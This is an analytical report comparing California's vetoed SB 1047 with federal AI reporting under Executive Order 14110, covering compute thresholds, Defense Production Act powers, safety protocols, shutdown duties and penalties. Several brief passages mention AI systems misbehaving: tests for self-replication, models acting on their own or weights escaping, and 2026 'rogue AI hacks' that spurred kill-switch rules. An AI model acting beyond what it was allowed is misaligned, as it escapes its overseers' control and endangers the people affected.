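# California's SB 1047 and federal oversight of frontier AI under Executive Order 14110

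## SB 1047, Executive Order 14110 and the agencies involved

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, already directed the US Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing models of about the same size. For nearly eight months of 2024, California's legislature and governor were therefore weighing rules for a handful of companies that federal officials had already begun to question. The bill might have repeated the order, added to it or interfered with it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

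### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT. A single general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question. "Frontier model" is a loose term, and neither government used it to define who had to comply. The order used "dual-use foundation model" and the bill used "covered model", and the two definitions differ.

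SB 1047 and Executive Order 14110 both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers, little by little until its predictions improve, and each adjustment takes multiplications and additions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. It gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 chips running continuously for a year.

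The 10^26 figure is a total number of operations, not a speed. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a September 2024 ABC News report on the two thresholds, mistakenly gave it as 10^26 operations per second. The order and the bill both use a speed, 10^20 operations per second, in their definitions of a large computing cluster. A cluster running at exactly that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days, though real training runs fall well short of a machine's theoretical maximum.

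Regulators care about total training compute because it tends to rise with ability. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute correlates with lower loss (the model's prediction error), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler call training compute only "a very crude proxy for risk", and none of these correlations is tight. But a developer can estimate it easily before training starts and cannot cut it much without weakening the model, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Tests of dangerous abilities would track risk better, but they require a trained model, and both governments wanted some of their rules to apply before training began.

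### Why both texts used 10^26

Executive Order 14110 came before SB 1047. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls the order's figure for training compute "the first living example of a compute threshold". The White House apparently chose the figure to exclude existing models and cover their successors, according to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who attended a briefing where an administration official explained the choice. Henshall (2023) reported his account for TIME in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*. At the time, the research organisation Epoch estimated that GPT-4, the most capable publicly available model, was at about a fifth of the threshold. Training compute at the frontier had been doubling roughly every six months, so a fivefold gap was equal to about fourteen months of growth.

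State Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote SB 1047, similarly defended the bill's computing threshold in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. He called it a clear way to exclude models that current evidence showed to be incapable of catastrophic harm, ABC News reported. In its analysis of the bill for a June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the threshold. Another estimate put the figure at a fifth, and OpenAI had not published its own. The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause harm on the scale the bill addressed.

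The threshold of 10^26 operations marked the limit of what developers had already built and tested. It was not based on a finding that models become dangerous at that point, as critics emphasized. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research nonprofit, saw "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that a company might build a comparable model while staying just under the threshold. The threshold also misses some of what happens after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, while the further training involved usually adds about 1% to the count.

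Heim and Koessler answer that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, picking out models that deserve a closer look, and that better evidence about each model should then determine what its developer must do. This seems a fair defence of the order, which required reports from developers above the threshold. It defends the bill less fully, because the bill required developers above the threshold not only to find out how dangerous their models were, which fits the filter idea, but also to take some precautions whatever their tests showed. Heim and Koessler do allow for such precautions, provided that a developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

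The Assembly committee recognized that the compute threshold could prove too high or too low. Better data and design might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, and a regulator would be overwhelmed with paperwork about them while far larger models were in use. Both governments therefore treated the threshold as provisional. The order allowed the Secretary of Commerce to replace it, and the bill would have had a state agency reset it by regulation from 2027.

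### What section 4 of the order set up

The provisions on frontier models are in section 4 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), most of which dealt with other matters, from immigration to civil rights. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring companies that were developing or intended to develop dual-use foundation models to report on their training plans, security and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. The section also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Once that guidance existed, companies were to report how their models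 performed in tests based on it. The order left open what would happen if a company reported a dangerous model. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, told Henshall that it was "totally unclear".

The federal bodies involved are the Department of Commerce and three bodies within it. Commerce is the cabinet department for trade and industry, and its secretary held the order's reporting powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for controlling exports of sensitive technology, ran the reporting scheme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the department's standards and measurement agency, and its AI guidance is voluntary unless another rule makes it binding. The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and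 Innovation in 2025.

### What SB 1047 would have done

Beyond requiring information, the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to write and follow a safety and security protocol before it began training a covered model, assess the trained model before releasing it, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. A model would have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, or if it was a substantial reworking of a model that already met those conditions. The state could have sued developers that broke these rules.

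The California attorney general would have enforced SB 1047 and could have sued for civil penalties, damages and court orders. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's own administration, would have updated the compute thresholds, written rules for the outside auditors developers would have had to hire, and issued guidance on avoiding critical harm. Earlier drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' certificates, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general, and the Assembly committee was still describing it in June 2024. The final text dropped the division and kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with the power to approve the agency's rules before they took effect.

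SB 1047 also required developers to consider guidance from two federal bodies, NIST and the AI Safety Institute, and required the state's own guidance to be consistent with theirs.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS surveys AI developers under the order |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
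| 28 August 2024 | The California Assembly passes the bill |
| 29 August 2024 | The California Senate gives final approval |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS proposes a rule for regular reporting |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's later bill on frontier AI |

The January survey went out two days before the order's 90-day deadline, so an initial form of federal reporting was in place before the bill existed. BIS proposed the rule that would have made reporting regular thirteen days after the bill's last vote and eighteen days before the veto. California's legislators therefore voted without having seen how Commerce meant to collect reports in the long run, while Newsom could read the proposal before deciding. In August, someone claiming that the bill overlapped with federal rules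 could point to the order and one survey. By the end of September, they could also compare the bill with a detailed federal proposal.

Announcing SB 1047 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener described Congress as "paralyzed" and the future of Executive Order 14110 as "in doubt", and argued that California therefore had to act. Trump revoked the order less than a year later, so when Newsom signed SB 53, exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047, a state law could no longer duplicate it.

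### Duplicate, complement and conflict

Two rules duplicate each other if obeying either one satisfies the other. If a café's lease and city law both forbid smoking indoors, the owner can comply with both by banning it there. Duplication can also run in only one direction. If the lease also bans smoking on the terrace, following the lease still satisfies city law, but following only city law may breach the lease.

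Two rules complement each other if each requires something the other does not and a person can comply with both. For example, a driver must have both a licence and insurance, and getting one does not satisfy the requirement for the other.

Two rules conflict if nobody can obey both, or if obeying one defeats the purpose of the other. If the fire code requires a shop's back door to open from the inside during opening hours and the landlord requires it to stay locked, the shopkeeper cannot obey both. If the landlord instead requires the shop to stack deliveries in the corridor leading to that door, the shopkeeper can obey both rules, but the deliveries would block people's escape in a fire.

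These tests apply to one duty at a time, because the order and the bill can duplicate each other on one point and complement each other on another. Provisions on the same subject do not necessarily duplicate each other. For example, until NIST had written its guidance, the order required a company to report the results of any red-teaming it had done on certain dangers but did not require it to do any, whereas the bill would have required the company to test.

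## Federal reporting under the Defense Production Act

An executive order directs federal agencies, and a president generally needs authority from Congress to bind private companies with one. In 2023 Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test frontier models or report on them, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed to build up American industry for the Korean War. This limited what the order could do, because the Act gives the president strong power to obtain information from companies but was not written to regulate product safety.

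### The power to demand information

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to require reports from "any person", inspect that person's records and premises, and take sworn testimony, where this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that these powers cover studies of whether US industry can support the national defence.

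The president has delegated this power to the Department of Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. When BIS proposed its AI reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it described the surveys it already ran under section 705 for the armed forces, NASA and other agencies. Most cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production.

Anyone who wilfully refuses to supply the information commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A court can also order a person to obey a subpoena and treat continued refusal as contempt. The fine alone would hardly deter a frontier developer, since it is one ten-thousandth of the $100 million training cost at which SB 1047 would have covered a model. The threat of a criminal conviction or a court order would have mattered more.

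Section 705 also limits duplicate requests for information. Before using the power, officials must define the purpose of their inquiry and be sure that no adequate data are available from "any Federal or other responsible agency". If California had already collected the same facts, a company might have argued that BIS should get them from the state, though the argument might have failed because the section does not define "other responsible agency".

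### What section 4.2(a) asked for

Biden used the Defense Production Act in section 4.2(a) of the order, published in the Federal Register in November 2023. Developers had to report their current and planned training and the physical and cyber protections around it. They also had to report who owned and held each model's weights (its parameters) and how they protected them. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

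Along with their red-team results, developers had to report what they had done in response, such as changing the model so that it performed better on the tests. Until NIST had written its guidance, the results they owed were those of any tests they had run on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
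- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The duty would have applied even to a cloud provider that had never trained a frontier model.

### The January survey and the September proposal

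On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the new duty. The headline could suggest that companies now had to test their models, which the order did not yet require.

A single survey could not provide information "on an ongoing basis", as the order required, and it reached only companies that BIS already knew about. The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have required companies to report without being asked. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, a company would have had to email BIS if it was training a model above the order's main threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed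 questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and 14 days to correct any incomplete answers. It would have had seven days to answer any clarifying questions, although it could have asked for longer.

A company planning to begin a large training run on 1 August would have had to include it in its notice of 15 April. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May, leaving officials two months to study the company's security before training began. But a company that decided in late April to start a run in May could have waited until 15 July to report the run, which by then might have been well under way or finished.

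A company that had reported once and had no further activity to report would have had to confirm this to BIS in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

BIS also allowed itself to ask about more than the order listed. The order lists three topics for developers, but BIS added a fourth, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks, and attributed it to section 4.2(a). Its questions were not limited to these topics either. BIS could therefore have asked a developer for much of what SB 1047 would have required in a safety and security protocol, though it could not have made a developer without a protocol write one.

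BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The range started at zero because the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. BIS took comments on the proposal until 11 October, twelve days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

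### What a reporting scheme could not do

A developer could have complied with the federal scheme by answering BIS's questions truthfully. If its tests had shown that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it would have had to report the result and any steps it had taken in response, but the scheme would have allowed it to release the model immediately afterward. Neither the order nor the proposed rule limited how dangerous a model could be or required BIS's approval before release. The penalties in section 705 apply to withholding or leaking information, regardless of any harm a model causes.

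BIS said the government might use the reports to encourage companies to develop particular kinds of models, judge which models defence contractors could safely use, or invest in countering a dangerous capability. These uses fit the Act's other main powers, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes. Title I lets the president make companies put federal contracts ahead of other work, and Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Both get industry to supply what the country needs, but neither requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. To keep a dangerous model off the market, officials would have had to use another legal power or persuade the developer.

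The public would not have seen the reports. If a company asks for confidential treatment, section 705 forbids officials to publish or disclose its information unless the president determines that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully violates this ban faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer. BIS promised to treat everything it received under the rule as confidential. This was reasonable, since a description of how a company guards its weights would be useful to a thief. But secrecy would also have kept the results of dangerous-capability tests from customers and outside researchers, and probably from California's officials. The state could not have counted on getting the information from Washington, even where both governments wanted the same facts.

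The reporting scheme also gave people harmed by a model no right to sue, and its only financial penalty was a criminal fine.

### Whether the Act covered AI safety

Critics argued that Biden had stretched a Cold War industrial law to cover a subject Congress had never put in it. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), which Ashley Mehra wrote for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University while a law student at Yale, makes this case in detail. Mehra accepts that section 705 is a plausible source for the reporting duties and that its language is broad, but argues that the president may use it only to carry out the Act, which is meant to ensure the availability of goods and services critical to national defence. The Act's definition of "national defense" includes military and energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

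Mehra contrasts the order with earlier presidents' uses of the Act. Eisenhower used it to expand mining for the defence stockpile, Ford to speed construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump to get ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case the government wanted more of something tangible. AI was not scarce, and Mehra puts the AI market's revenue in the year or so after the order at more than $214 billion. The order instead sought information about models, on grounds that included discrimination, job losses and the labelling of AI-generated content. Mehra suggests that a court might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant it.

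Two parts of this argument are weaker than the rest. The passages Mehra quotes about labelling, discrimination and jobs come from the order's opening sections, which set out its general aims for AI policy. Section 4.2(a) gives a narrower reason for the reporting requirement, which is to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. The economic part of the major questions argument also looks weak for a reporting requirement. BIS estimated that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which would cost about $1 million at $200 an hour. Mehra expects further costs from delayed products, but the proposed rule would not have made any company delay a release.

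BIS had set out its justification in the proposed rule, four months before Mehra's paper. It began by describing how manufacturers were using AI models in military products to make aircraft and missile launchers more accurate, to separate signals from noise in satellites and radar, and to detect cyberattacks faster. BIS said that dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products, and that other countries were working to build them into their own defences. The government therefore needed to know how many US companies could make such models and what the models were like, so that it could decide whether to encourage more development.

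BIS then extended the argument to safety. An unreliable model inside a weapon or other military equipment could cause a fatal accident, so officials needed to know how developers had tested it. An enemy might disable or manipulate a model, so officials also needed to know how well developers had secured it. Foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons. BIS wanted the results of developers' tests for dangerous capabilities so that it could judge whether the defence industry needed investment to counter them.

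The defence is persuasive for the count of companies and clusters, which is close to an ordinary industrial survey. It is reasonably good for testing and security, because the armed forces need to know whether they can rely on what they buy. It fits least well when the question is whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen. That has little to do with what American factories and software firms can produce, though the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. On balance, BIS had a respectable legal case for demanding reports. Its case would have been much weaker if it had ordered developers to meet a safety standard, since it justified every part of the rule by the government's need for information. Even Mehra thought that courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security weaknesses in order to guard against foreign adversaries.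 Trump revoked Biden's order the month Mehra's paper appeared, so no court had to settle the question.

Critics have accused both Republican and Democratic presidents of stretching the Act, and for purposes other than AI. Mehra also criticises Trump for using it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Biden for using it to speed up baby formula production. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that administrations of both parties have used.

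### Lapse and renewal in 2025 and 2026

Most of the Act's powers are temporary and need periodic renewal by Congress. They lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress extended them in November to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and in December to 30 September 2026 (updated version, February 2026). Trump signed a stopgap spending law extending them again on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). A draft of the law's provisions set the new expiry date at 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). In October, Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026) reported a new order under the Act about energy supplies.

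The Defense Production Act's lapse in the autumn of 2025 did not affect AI reporting, because Trump had revoked Biden's order in January. The lapse might not have interrupted the power to demand information either. Section 705 is not among the provisions Congress exempted from expiry, but under its wording the power lasts for two years after the Act ends. A president could therefore probably bring back the reports without a new law, at least for some time.

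The House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000 and create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defence. As of August 2026 the Senate had no matching bill.

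## What SB 1047 required that the federal order did not

The Defense Production Act let BIS do little more than require developers to disclose information. California can legislate directly for public safety, so SB 1047 could also regulate developers' conduct, including by requiring them to act with care. Whether the bill duplicated the order depends mostly on this difference.

A person can comply with a duty to disclose by telling the truth, however bad it is, but a duty of care requires them to behave reasonably whether or not anyone asks. Suppose one law makes landlords tell tenants when an engineer last inspected the boiler, and another makes them keep the boiler safe. A landlord who truthfully answers "never" has obeyed the disclosure law but is probably breaking the safety law. A landlord who services the boiler every year but ignores the tenants' questions about it is probably obeying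 the safety law but breaking the disclosure law.

A developer could have protected its model's weights with a single shared password, described this accurately to BIS and fully complied with the federal order. Under SB 1047, California could have sued that developer for failing to take reasonable precautions. Obeying one rule would not have satisfied the other, so the two are complementary even though both concern the theft of weights. SB 1047 could have duplicated the order only where the bill also required disclosure.

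### Before training

The final text of SB 1047 passed by the California Legislature would have required developers to put reasonable protections in place against theft, misuse and unsafe modification before they began training a covered model. The protections had to be appropriate to the risk, including the risk from highly skilled, well-funded attackers.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the training run, the model and any modified copies under its control. Copies that other people had downloaded were exempt. The developer had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company had come to rely on the model. Opponents called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch", and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected in a letter to Wiener that it would burden new models excessively. Newsom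 vetoed the bill but later returned to the idea. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that include a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

Most of a developer's preparation would have gone into the safety and security protocol. In it, the developer had to describe its precautions and its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure had to account for the possibility that people would alter the model after training or use it to build another dangerous model. The developer also had to say when it would shut the model down, and to write the protocol's requirements in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them.

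SB 1047 required developers to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review their safety protocol every year, and publish it. They could redact trade secrets, confidential information and anything that would endanger the public, but the attorney general could ask for the full version. The federal scheme would not have required developers to publish anything.

### Before use or release

SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on developers before they used a model for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. A company whose engineers wanted to write software with a new model would therefore have had to finish its safety assessment first, even if it planned no public release.

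The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It could disregard harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable.

SB 1047 would also have barred a developer from using or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Nothing in the order or the proposed federal rule resembled this ban. It was worded more strictly than the duties around it because it depended on whether the risk existed, while they concerned the developer's effort. Read literally, it would have applied to a careful developer whose tests had missed a danger, though a court might have softened this by asking what the developer could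 have known.

The bill listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, none of them decisive:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk

Because developers would have been compared with one another, a lab that fell behind its rivals on safety would have had a weaker defence in court, and an improvement at one lab could have raised the standard for the rest. The June draft analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final wording, which required reasonable care, was a real concession because a developer can more easily show that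 it took care than vouch for a result.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the lack of standard measures of AI safety would make compliance hard for both developers and auditors. This is a fair complaint about the bill's first years, because the bill did not require the state to issue guidance until 1 January 2027. Until then, developers would have had only industry practice and whatever NIST and the AI Safety Institute had published.

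### After release

The developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first using or releasing the model and every year while it remained available. The statement would have had to cover the critical harms the model might cause, the outcome of the assessment and the risk that the protocol might be insufficient. Andreessen Horowitz's letter attacked an earlier draft in which officers signed under penalty of perjury, a provision that was not in the final text.

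SB 1047 also required the developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted material and publish a redacted copy of the report. The state's binding rules for these audits were not due until 1 January 2027, so the first auditors would have had to follow "best practices" when few had been established.

The developer had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The term covered four kinds of event: a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of its controls, or its unauthorised use to cause critical harm. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which would have excluded many events. SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, did not cover the first rogue AI hacks of 2026, one of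 which involved OpenAI. Wiener called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047's definition fits such behaviour better, but it might also have excluded a break-in that did little damage.

The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who went to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. An employee could report a breach of the bill, or any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even one too small for the bill to cover. The protection extended to corporate officers and to contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it a monthly update. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of AI companies argued that financial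 incentives led the companies to avoid effective oversight. BIS would have relied on what companies told it, and the order did not protect an employee who knew a company's answer was false.

### The duties compared

The table covers developers only and treats the federal rule as final in the form BIS proposed.

| Subject | SB 1047 | Order and proposed rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the model | Install reasonable protections | No duty | Complement |
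| Describing the security | Publish a redacted protocol and give the attorney general the rest on request | Describe protections to BIS in confidence | Partly duplicate |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down promptly | No duty | Complement |
| Safety protocol | Write, follow and publish one | No duty to have one | Complement |
| Testing | Assess the model before use or release | No duty to test until NIST guidance applied, and then unclear | Complement |
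| Test results | Keep full records and report the outcome to the attorney general | Report red-team results to BIS | Partly duplicate |
| Release | Withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | No limit | Complement |
| Training plans | No advance notice as such | Report plans for the next six months | Complement |
| Ownership of weights | No duty to report | Report who owns and holds them | Complement |
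| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | No separate duty | Complement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty | Complement |
| Whistleblowers | Protect them | No provision | Complement |

The state and federal requirements would have partly overlapped on security and testing. A developer would have written much the same account of its security for both governments and could have used one set of tests for both. It would still have had to file twice, because SB 1047's duties applied in addition to those under other laws and BIS's proposal did not provide for accepting state filings. The extra work would have been small, since BIS estimated that all the federal paperwork would take each company about eight weeks of one person's time a year.

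The test results relevant to the order and the bill also overlap less than they seem to. Suppose a red team finds that a model can explain a dangerous laboratory technique that university textbooks also explain. If the finding came from a test on biological weapons, the developer would have had to report it to BIS under the order, but could have discounted it in its state assessment because the information was already public.

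### One training run under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer decides in March 2026 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It rents the computing power for $200 million, trains from 1 June to 30 September and releases the model on 1 December. It plans no other large run. The Federal Register text set no deadline for BIS to send its questions, so the calendar's two-week gap between each notice and the questions is an assumption.

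| Date | Federal filing | State duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2026 | Notify BIS of the planned run | |
| 29 May 2026 | Answer BIS's questions | |
| Before 1 June 2026 | | Have security, shutdown capability and protocol in place; publish the redacted protocol and send it to the attorney general |
| 15 July 2026 | Notify BIS that the run is under way | |
| 28 August 2026 | Answer further questions | |
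| 15 October 2026 | Notify BIS of the run just finished | |
| 28 November 2026 | Answer further questions, including on test results | |
| Before 1 December 2026 | | Finish the assessment, test records and safeguards |
| 31 December 2026 | | Send the signed statement of compliance |
| 15 January 2027 to 15 July 2028 | Confirm each quarter that there is nothing new, seven times in all | |
| Every year | | Hire an auditor, review the protocol, send a new statement |

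The developer could have drawn on its draft protocol to answer BIS in May. The federal filings are tied to training and end in July 2028, but the state duties last as long as the model is available. If the developer withdrew the model at the end of 2029, it would have to keep its protocol and test records until the end of 2034.

Suppose that on 10 February 2027 the developer learns that someone has copied the weights, in circumstances that clearly raise the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 1047, it must tell the attorney general by 13 February. Its next federal reporting deadline is 15 April, 64 days after the discovery, and it is unclear whether the developer would have to report the theft even then. The text of the proposed federal rule required the company only to confirm that it had no new large training run or computing cluster, although BIS, in its explanation of the rule, also mentioned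 reporting updates to earlier answers.

### What a violation could have cost

The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later one. For this developer, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The bill based the computing cost on cloud market prices, so a developer could not have reduced the penalty by owning its chips. The June draft had based the penalty on the full cost of developing the model, excluding labour.

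These penalties applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the $500 million threshold in the definition of critical harm. If a developer released its model without reasonable safeguards and an attacker used it to wreck a water company's pumps, the state could have sought the $20 million. If the developer's only violation was publishing its protocol a month late, the state could have asked a court to order compliance but could not have claimed a percentage of the training cost.

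The bill did not say how to count violations. If a court had treated failures to test the model, add safeguards and withhold it as three violations, the maximum penalty for one bad release could have been $140 million. Damages, including punitive damages, would have been additional, and the bill did not cap them.

Andreessen Horowitz correctly said that remedies of this kind went "well beyond existing tort law", the law under which people sue for injuries and losses. It noted that contracts between software companies and their users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial loss, whereas the final text of the bill voided any contract term that waived or shifted liability under it. It is less clear that the penalties were excessive. A $20 million penalty would be serious but hardly ruinous for a company able to spend $200 million on one training run, though it is 2,000 times the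 maximum federal fine for refusing to answer BIS.

### Whether the labs had already promised it

Wiener defended the bill by saying it asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. The Assembly committee said the risk assessments were broadly in line with procedures that developers "already claim to implement". This argument makes the bill seem easy to comply with, but critics could also use it to argue that the bill was unnecessary.

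OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener that cited the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments among existing federal efforts. One passage wrongly describes them as part of the executive order. Seven companies, including OpenAI, made the commitments in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments had no legal force, so SB 1047 could not have duplicated federal law by repeating them.

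The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The companies promised to test new models internally and externally for dangers that included biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, and to limit access to unreleased weights. They also promised to publish their models' capabilities and safety evaluations, share information about risks and reward outsiders who found flaws. Other promises, such as marking AI-generated images and researching bias, had no counterpart in SB 1047. The companies did not promise to withhold dangerous models, maintain the ability to shut them down, report incidents by a deadline or hire auditors. They intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House called them only a first step towards binding rules.

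At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the companies made commitments that came closer to SB 1047's requirements. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they committed to define intolerable levels of risk and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the extreme, they would "not … develop or deploy a model" whose risks they could not keep below those levels. This resembles the bill's ban on release and goes further on development. But each company would choose its own threshold and judge whether its models had crossed it, whereas under the bill a court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable.

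Many of these safety frameworks did not exist when the legislature voted in August 2024. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Eight of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then had still not published the framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

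Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their 2023 promises, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done each one. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

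These scores measure what companies had disclosed, which may be less than what they had done. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures private, and they had not promised to publish them. Some of the 16 hardly develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, were among the companies most likely to train a covered model, and each scored at least 60%. Wiener's claim therefore holds up better for the large labs than the average suggests. The low score for weight security mainly shows that outsiders could not check whether companies had kept their promise. SB 1047 would have helped by giving auditors and the attorney general access to unredacted documents.

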